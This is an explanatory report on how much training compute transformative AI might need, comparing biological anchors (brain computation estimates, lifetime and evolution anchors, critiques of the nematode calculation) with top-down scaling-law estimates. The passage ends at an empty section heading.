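# How much compute transformative AI needs: evidence from brains and evolution versus evidence from measured machine-learning trends

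## The question and the two kinds of evidence

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasts of when it will arrive depend on how much computation, or compute, it would take to train such a system. Nobody can measure that amount in advance. Some researchers estimate it from biology, using the computation involved in running a brain, learning through childhood, or the whole evolution of nervous systems. Others extend measured trends in how AI systems improve with more compute. The estimates differ enormously. The best-known biological study, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), weighs hypotheses whose central values run from about 10^28 to about 10^41 arithmetic operations.

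Compute is only one input to AI, alongside data and algorithms. In a 2022 guide to Cotra's work, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gave several reasons for focusing on compute. Many of the methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. Compute also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) adds that data needs grow more slowly than compute. Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, and the most efficient way to scale up is to increase both at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only about ten times the data. This argument is weaker for work such as robotics, where good data is already scarce.

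### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while processing speed is the number of FLOP performed per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second needs a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^21 FLOP.

Forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the totals are so large. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, between three and four orders of magnitude more. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's site, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if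 its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Training a model and running it each require compute. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a process that Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes as trial and error on a massive scale. Running means using the finished model. In a simple network, each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per input, so a language model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a word or piece of a word. Training takes about three times as much compute per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on ten trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as running the finished model on thirty trillion tokens.

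The distinction between training and running a system matters for the biological evidence, because a brain's processing speed is most directly evidence of how much compute a comparable system needs to run. Estimating the compute needed to train it takes further assumptions. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computing for the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that the hardware needed for training is related to the hardware needed for running, and that this was why the funder was interested in the subject.

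The compute available to run a trained model also limits its effect on the world. In its 2023 framework, Epoch AI estimated that all existing AI hardware could perform at most about 10^22 FLOP per second. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and if software as efficient as the brain had existed then, that hardware could have run about ten million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human labour force of around three billion. That limit has since risen quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips by November 2026. That is more than half the maximum estimated for the whole world in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers have also learned to improve performance by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, a gain that a count of training FLOP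 does not include.

### Transformative AI and the compute requirement

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He thought AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI technology would probably qualify too if it were powerful enough to drive the transition directly. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence", usually understood as a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, so a system could lack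 many human abilities and still be transformative.

Later forecasters defined transformative AI more specifically, but their definitions differ somewhat. Cotra asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model of which many running copies would have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This dates the training run, and the impact could come later. The 2023 Epoch AI framework dates transformative AI by its results, most importantly the first year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defined milestones by the share of cognitive tasks AI could do. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much compute, adjusted for better algorithms, as AI able to do a fifth of them. On that estimate, the choice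 of milestone alone can change the compute requirement by the same factor.

The compute requirement is the total FLOP needed to train a transformative system with the algorithms of a stated year. The year matters because of algorithmic progress, which each year reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose the requirement is 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and algorithmic progress cuts it to a third every year. After six years the same system needs 729 times less, or about 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP. These two figures are the same estimate, stated for different years. Cotra's estimates are for 2020 algorithms, while a personal estimate accompanying the Epoch AI framework is for 2023 algorithms, with a central value of about 10^32 FLOP and a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Comparing them requires converting them to the same year's algorithms.

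The conversion is less reliable than it looks, because the estimates of algorithmic progress that *The Closing Window* (2026) cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over three years, the lowest rate would reduce a compute requirement by a factor of 27, and the highest by a factor of 216,000.

A better algorithm does not necessarily reduce compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this factor as a function f(C), where the newer method needs only C/f(C) FLOP to match the older one's performance with C. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that takes in text one item at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times the transformer's compute to reach an easy target and 29 times to reach a harder one. An earlier study had attributed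 a 22,000-fold gain to algorithms between 2012 and 2023. At small scales Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold, and they recovered most of the rest only by extrapolating to much larger runs. This was a long extrapolation, since their own models had under 30 million parameters. Scale dependence still matters for any requirement of the form "10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms", because such a run would be more than eight orders of magnitude larger than any known one, and nobody knows how 2020 algorithms would perform at that scale.

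### From a requirement to a date

A compute-based forecast combines an estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires with a projection of how the compute developers can afford will grow. That growth depends on how much they spend on a training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how good the algorithms are. Spending times FLOP per dollar gives physical training compute. Multiplying that by the gain from better algorithms since a base year gives effective compute. For example, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) estimates that a given level of capability needed about ten times less physical compute in 2024 than in 2022, so each FLOP in 2024 counted as about ten effective FLOP in 2022 terms. A forecaster can treat algorithmic progress as growth in effective compute or as a fall in the requirement, but doing both counts it twice.

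The forecast date is the year in which affordable effective compute reaches the requirement. If R is the requirement, E the effective compute affordable today (both in terms of the same year's algorithms) and g the yearly growth factor, then

years to wait = log(R/E) / log(g).

Suppose transformative AI requires 10^32 FLOP and an affordable training run provides 10^26, a gap of six orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), it closes the gap in about 11 years, compared with about 6 years if it grows 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the first rate as roughly what Cotra expected and the second as what later data showed.

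The same arithmetic shows how far an error in the compute requirement moves the date. An error of one order of magnitude moves it by 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and by about one year at the faster. Even the thirteen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest hypotheses correspond to 23 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster. But constant growth is a simplification. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, and once spending reaches such a cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms then have to close most of the remaining gap, so a high requirement can delay the date by much more than the toy example suggests.

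Analysts can check estimates of compute growth against new data each year. In Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates come close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch observes in training compute. Nobody can check an estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs in this way until such a system exists. This report is about that requirement, and it discusses growth rates only where they affect how to judge the evidence for it.

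### Bottom-up and top-down estimates

A bottom-up estimate derives the compute requirement from facts about brains, lifetimes of learning or evolution. In the simplest version, a researcher estimates how many FLOP per second would match the activity of a nervous system, then multiplies by the time the learning or evolution took to get a rough figure for the compute needed to train a machine. Cotra called each such hypothesis a biological anchor. The approach treats the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. It needs no data on the performance of present AI systems, so researchers could use it long before those systems worked well. Its weak point is the step from animals to machines, because neuroscience does not measure how efficiently a training method learns compared with a child or natural selection.

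A top-down estimate extends measured trends in machine-learning performance. Researchers train models of many sizes, measure each one's prediction error, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, for how the error falls as compute grows. They then estimate how much compute would reduce the error to a level they would count as transformative. In 2023, Epoch AI set that level at the point where a model's writing becomes nearly indistinguishable from a human's. Under Epoch's framework, fewer than about 10^35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, would probably be enough to reach that point for passages longer than an average scientific manuscript. Other top-down estimates start from the share of real work that deployed systems can already do. Top-down estimates don't need evidence from brains. Their doubtful step is deciding what prediction error, or what score on a set of tasks, corresponds to an economic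 transformation that has not happened yet.

Some methods use both kinds of evidence. Cotra's neural network and genome anchors, which together have three quarters of the weight in her forecast, base processing speed on the brain and the amount of training data on machine-learning experiments. The part of a forecast that projects growth works with either kind of requirement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines a top-down requirement with adjustable assumptions about investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. A user can replace that requirement with Cotra's distribution and keep the other settings the same, so that any change in the forecast date comes from the requirement.

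## Neuroscience estimates of how much the brain computes

Neuroscientists can estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do what the brain does. They cannot measure the brain's speed directly in FLOP per second, because the brain does not work in floating-point operations. One approach is to model the brain's cells and count the arithmetic operations in the model. Another is to take a program that already does the work of one part of the brain and scale up the compute it uses to the whole brain.

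The first approach depends heavily on how much detail the model needs. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom with estimates for many levels of detail. They estimated that a coarse model of networks of neurons would take 10^15 FLOP per second and that a simulation of individual molecules would take 10^43.

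### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec took the second approach in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, as part of a forecast of human-level AI for about 2010. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that first processes what we see, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, so Moravec divided the visual field into a million patches, one per fibre. He took the retina's task to be detecting edges and motion in each patch. In his experience with robot vision, one detection took a program about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second, roughly the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate images apart. This gives

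10^6 patches × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

Moravec then multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives the book's result as 10^13 operations per second, which implies a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith gives Moravec's figure as 10^14, using a factor of 100,000 based on weight. The right factor is unclear. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, the junctions between neurons. Depending on the factor, the same retina estimate gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain.

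The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. More recent models try to predict the firing of its output cells. Carlsmith used two such neural networks, one fitted to salamander cells and one to primate cells, to estimate 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second for the retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this estimate up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second.

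These networks probably use more computation than the retina's task requires. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to a tiny black-and-white image. An efficient image classifier can sort ten larger colour images per second into a thousand categories with about half as much computation.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He put most weight on the mechanistic method, which models the brain's cells. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at synapses. Carlsmith reasoned that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out much of the chemistry. The main calculation multiplies three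 quantities.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP per second | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The synapse count comes from about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The spike rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith based it mostly on evidence about energy use. One study calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

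The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. The high figure covers a more detailed model, in which the effect of each spike rises and fades over time. This takes about 40 FLOP per spike, and the high figure leaves some margin above that. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) simplifies the calculation to 10^15 synapses, one spike per second at each synapse and one FLOP per spike, which gives 10^15 FLOP per second.

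A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second. For the whole brain, this takes about 10^13 FLOP per second with the simple units used in artificial neural networks, and about 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the currents across a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thought many computational neuroscientists would consider the Hodgkin-Huxley equations more detailed than necessary.

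Learning requires further computation because synapses change with experience. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike for this, which keeps the total in the same range, but called learning one of the largest uncertainties. He added nothing substantial for other signalling, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of these signals are slower, less precisely targeted or less clearly relevant to the brain's performance.

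The range depends on the assumption that a synapse takes no compute to model while no spike is arriving. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would bring the total to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second. But counting small components can greatly overstate what a machine does. Carlsmith applied the same method to the V100, a chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch up to 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP each time a transistor switches gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, but the chip can actually perform about 10^14. Someone who used this method without knowing how the chip worked would overestimate its speed 200,000-fold.

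### How complex is one neuron?

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2019; journal version 2021). They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to do this accurately. Carlsmith calculated that running this network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second. A brain of 10^11 such neurons would then take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second, which is 20,000 times the top of his main range.

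Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When the team removed its effects from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs do more than the simple addition assumed in the simplest models.

The step from there to 10^21 is much weaker. The seven-layer network is only an upper limit on the simulated neuron's complexity, and the team thought a smaller network might be enough. The brain may not need millisecond precision for every spike. Predicting a system can also take far more compute than the system usefully performs. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do everything a supercomputer can.

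Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: teaching a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons compute far more than the simple models allow. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith's second method, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain. He applied it to the retina and also to the visual cortex, which he compared with the image classifier mentioned above. The classifier uses 10^10 FLOP per second to classify ten images a second, about as many as a person can recognise. His middle estimate assumes that matching human vision would take 100 times as much compute, and that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing the compute for the task by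 its share of the brain's capacity gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the whole brain. His full range is 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

This is close to the mechanistic range, but the agreement means little because Carlsmith described both adjustments as largely made up. He also questioned whether it makes sense to assign a share of the visual cortex to classifying images, since the visual cortex also handles prediction, movement and learning.

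The third method uses thermodynamics to set an upper limit on how much the brain computes. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough at body temperature for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If each FLOP erases one bit, that is also the limit in FLOP per second. This limit falls to about 10^21 for 8-bit arithmetic and to 10^19 with the circuits that computers now use for multiplication.

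However, this ceiling limits how much ordinary computer arithmetic could run on the brain's energy, and the brain may not compute that way. In principle, a system can perform long computations while erasing very few bits, so a computer might need more FLOP than the ceiling allows to do the same work. Still, several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that the true requirement was probably far below the ceiling.

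The fourth method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the study, Carlsmith described two such estimates without checking them. Christiano thought the brain's communication capacity was no better than a V100's, which suggests 10^14 FLOP per second or less. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step in a standard test of how fast supercomputers search a network. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP per step, and applying this ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The two results differ by at least a factor of 100, partly because each assumes that the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as a particular kind of machine.

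Carlsmith judged that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second is a plausible range for matching the brain, and that 10^15 is more likely than not enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He found the arguments for figures below his main range stronger than those for figures above it. But Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, spoke to experts for his estimate, and he warned that those willing to speak to him may have leaned towards low figures.

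Neuroscientists also have no complete working model of even a simple nervous system to check the method against. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers did not know enough about what the simulation should contain, and this seemed to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power.

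### Could a mind run on less?

Yudkowsky argues that a skilled designer could build a mind at least as capable as a human's that needs fewer FLOP per second than the brain uses. He supports this claim with arguments about serial speed, noise and energy, as part of a wider critique of forecasts based on biology.

Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in a moment of perception must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of operations at once. A computer can perform a billion sequential steps each second, and it can imitate 1,000 parallel operations by doing them one after another. Parallel operations cannot always replace sequential ones, because some calculations need the result of one step before they can start the next. Fast hardware can therefore use every method available to the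 brain, as well as some that are not.

This is a good argument that the minimum for a computer is no higher than the brain's own figure, but it doesn't establish how much lower the minimum is. For some tasks it may be no lower, since Christiano expected that on at least a few tasks the brain uses most of its resources in a nearly optimal way. If so, a machine that had to match people at everything would need about as much computation as the brain, while one with narrower abilities might need much less.

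The argument from noise is that synapses are unreliable, so the brain needs many of them to do what a few transistors do exactly. Carlsmith cites some support from recordings, including a 2017 study suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If much of the rest is redundant, a model could track those variables and ignore most individual spikes. How much this would reduce the total compute needed is unknown, and Carlsmith named it as the topic he would most like to have investigated further.

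The argument from energy is the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for its computation. But this measures energy per operation, and a machine that wastes energy on each operation may still perform no more operations than its task needs. Dividing the ceiling of 7 × 10^21 erasures a second by half a million gives about 10^16, well inside Carlsmith's range, so the energy figure is compatible with the usual estimates of how much the brain computes. Yudkowsky also uses the figure as a sign that evolution leaves large inefficiencies in complicated systems, especially recent ones such as human intelligence. That is plausible, but it relies on an analogy between the brain's hardware and its software.

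A language model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second runs at 10^13 FLOP per second, assuming two FLOP per parameter for each token. That is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Models now write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems, both of which Carlsmith used in 2020 as examples of what brains can do. This supports Yudkowsky for those tasks, but with some uncertainty, because developers rarely publish the size of their best models. It does not show that so little computation would be enough for everything people do.

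### The cost of running and the cost of training

An estimate of the brain's computation is evidence of an amount that would be enough to run a mind, given the right software and enough memory, though other designs might need less. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge with only a steel one to study. The builder can work out that 100,000 bricks would do the job of the steel, but still doesn't know the smallest number that would be enough.

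Having enough computing power to run a human-level AI also does not mean being able to create one. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range. *Biological Anchors* argues that such a machine had not already produced human-level AI because training a model takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier in Carlsmith's report uses about 10^10 FLOP to process an image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

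That ratio varies from system to system, and neuroscience does not provide its value for a human-level mind. Any training estimate based on the brain figure also has that figure's four orders of magnitude of uncertainty, plus any uncertainty about how much experience the system needs.

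## Estimates from a human lifetime and from evolution

Two of Cotra's biological anchors estimate training compute from the total computation that nervous systems have performed, either in one person growing up or in all animals since the first neurons. This avoids having to convert the compute needed to run a system into the compute needed to train it.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to an adult at peak productivity. Using her central figure for the brain's processing speed, this gives

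10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Carlsmith's range for the brain would put the total between 10^22 and 10^26. The central value was only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, and the largest known training runs have since exceeded that value.

Cotra did not expect training to be that cheap. She multiplied the figure by 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", and gave four reasons for moving it upwards:

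- Machine-learning models need far more experience than people do. At human reading speed, GPT-3's training text amounts to about 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play.
- For her other anchors, Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's processing speed. Larger models also need more data, so a tenfold increase in speed raises training compute about a hundredfold.
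- Christiano had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. They tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in the cost of making them. Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was more like the cost of making something.
- Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects. Researchers would need extra computation to give a model the same start.

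This brought the median to 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford. AlphaStar cost roughly a million dollars to train, and she reasoned that if a somewhat larger run could produce a transformative model, some company would have paid for it. She ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for larger values. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved the median to 10^28 FLOP.

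In the report, plugging in the brain's speed gives 10^24, and the factor of 1,000 raises that to 10^27. Epoch AI's guide to the report combines these steps, giving 10^27 as the result of the first. Only the 10^24 is a count of biological computation. The other four orders of magnitude come mainly from experience with machine learning, comparisons with other technologies and a judgement about what companies would have done by 2020.

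Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 5%. She saw two ways it could be right, and thought both were unlikely. A model thousands of times smaller than the brain might be enough if it could learn from feedback every few seconds, or a brain-sized model might learn from far fewer examples than the trends of the time implied.

The calculation also starts at birth, when the genome has already supplied the brain's structure and its ways of learning. The 10^24 FLOP exclude the evolution that produced them. This omission is harmless if engineers can design an equally good starting point with little computation, but if they have to run a computational search for one, the search could take much more compute than the lifetime of learning that follows.

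### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor includes the whole cost of that search. Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the animals alive at any moment she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms with a present population of 10^20 to 10^22. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. The total is

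10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra also describes the period as about a billion years, but the difference is too small to matter here. She chose a worm because large brains have been rare for most of history. Today's seven billion humans together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But there were far fewer humans in the past, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed similar.

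She thought engineers could do better than natural selection, because animal populations depend on how many creatures a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need, and because survival is a noisy test of ability. Yet she left the median at 10^41, partly because she might have missed other computation, such as simulating the DNA of ancestors with very few neurons. Lowering the anchor by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the highest of her neural network anchors, at about 10^38, although it was meant to represent a less efficient way of training. She gave it a long tail of lower values and a weight of 10%, and gave another 10% to the possibility that the requirement is higher still.

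Her own comparison with AlphaStar suggests that the median is too high. All of AlphaStar's training took about as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution, if evolution used 10^25 FLOP per second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

### The dispute over nematodes

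Critics call the nematode calculation absurd, arguing that a worm's computation has no bearing on how humans evolved and that a forecaster who accepts such a number has probably made other poor judgements. Evolutionary history gives the first point some support. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses as a tiny wormlike creature that was also an ancestor of nematodes. It lived at least 560 million years ago, so nematodes have evolved separately from our ancestors for nearly all of the period that Cotra counted.

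There is still a case for counting the branches of evolution that did not lead to intelligence. Epoch AI's guide interprets evolution as a very large search that eventually found the human brain. Someone repeating that search would not know in advance which branch leads to intelligence, and might have to spend compute on many that don't.

Counting a different set of animals changes the total by about three orders of magnitude in either direction. Before agriculture, fewer than 10^7 humans were alive. If our ancestors had always performed as much computation as 10^7 human brains, the total would be 10^38 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom instead counted neurons. They estimated 10^24 in insects and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. This gave a deliberately high figure of 10^25 neurons at any one time, most of them not in our ancestors. If a simple model of each neuron uses 1,000 FLOP per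 second, the total would be 10^44 FLOP.

Astral Codex Ten defended the forecast on different grounds, arguing that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the result. Critics reply that a method isn't trustworthy just because two of its bad estimates cancel out. The defence is right about the forecast's central date, but it also implies that the evolution anchor adds little to that date. The middle anchors don't use the nematode figures, so they need to be judged on their own assumptions.

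### How far corrections move the number

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft Ahuja and Schmidt wrote for a 2023 mentorship programme, collects published criticisms of the estimate and works out how each would affect it. It also proposes two upper bounds.

| Change to the calculation | Resulting total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original estimate | 10^41 |
| Add a world like the video game Minecraft | 10^41 (adds 5 × 10^27) |
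| Add a simulation of the atmosphere | 10^41 (adds 4 × 10^29) |
| Simulate life and its surroundings atom by atom | 10^60 |
| Convert the Earth's energy supply into computation | 10^45 |
| Allow for luck in the evolution of intelligence | 10^41 to 10^47 |
| Convert energy at the human brain's efficiency | at most 6 × 10^40 |
| Convert energy at the human body's efficiency | at most 2 × 10^40 |

Several of these changes concern the environment. Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems, but Nuño Sempere objected that a computer would also have to simulate the world the animals live in. He suggested Minecraft and atmospheric models as possible comparisons. The compute they require is negligible beside 10^41 FLOP, but only because the calculation runs a single copy for the whole planet. Cotra's estimate allots 10^4 FLOP per second to each worm, so the environment would take more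 compute than the brains if it needed more than that per creature. Giving every worm its own Minecraft world would take about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

The atom-by-atom figure comes from a blogger who assumed one FLOP per second for each atom. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was probably much too low, but they doubted that every atom mattered. They spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve and made little progress. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. If so, simulating the environment could take little compute, but nobody has shown how simple such an environment could be.

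Ege Erdil's estimate starts from the energy the Earth receives, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which avoids the need to count animals. With this energy, a computer close to absolute zero could erase about 10^47 bits a year if each erasure used the minimum energy physics allows. Erdil reduced this figure by about eleven orders of magnitude to allow for the Earth's higher temperature, the many erasures each FLOP requires, the inefficiency of real systems and the energy that played no part in evolution. This leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

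Ahuja and Schmidt reached their lower bounds by using the efficiency of the human brain or body in place of the physical limit, but that change alone cannot explain such low numbers. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, the Earth's energy over a billion years would provide 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Reaching 10^40 requires further reductions of more than six orders of magnitude, for example for sunlight that never powers a nervous system. Their best guesses were even lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

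Other critics questioned how closely evolution's search resembles training. Marius Hobbhahn reduced the anchor's weight to 3%, arguing that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. Shulman and Bostrom described several sources of inefficiency. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Intelligence also has drawbacks, such as a greater need for food, so selection often works against it. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding these inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude of compute, and saw no good way to narrow the range. This uncertainty is larger than any single change in the table, so a more careful count of animals would do little to improve the estimate.

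### Is Earth a fair sample?

The evolution anchor is the amount of compute used in a single run of evolution that succeeded. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, another run of the same size would probably succeed too. But intelligence might evolve on only one planet in 10^1000, in which case almost every rerun would fail. Either way, people would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved. Because of this effect, which Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect, our existence alone may not show that intelligence is easy to evolve.

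Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a coin toss that creates ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, each in a numbered room. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers in some group. Someone who doesn't know their room number should then consider heads and tails equally likely. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads.

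The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because that view implies vastly more observers like us. But the assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists, which many people find hard to accept.

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the answer depends on details of the evolutionary record. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex learning and tool use separately from humans, which suggests that these abilities are not extremely hard to evolve once animals have nervous systems. However, nervous systems evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence.

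The timing of evolution on Earth gives some further evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Suppose that evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. On the few planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. The Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests that there were only a few hard steps. In a model with seven, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence do so as early as the Earth did. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the timing doesn't limit how improbable each step was.

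Erdil tried to quantify the selection effect using a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space, after about six hard steps. Repeating evolution on 10^20 simulated planets would multiply the compute required by 10^20, but a single longer run would need far less. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows roughly as t^n, so with six steps, a run about 2,000 times as long raises the chance by a factor of 10^20. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. It could be zero if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last ten million years, because evenly spaced hard steps would put the last one about 300 million years ago, before any of those abilities appeared.

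### Why the anchors are so far apart

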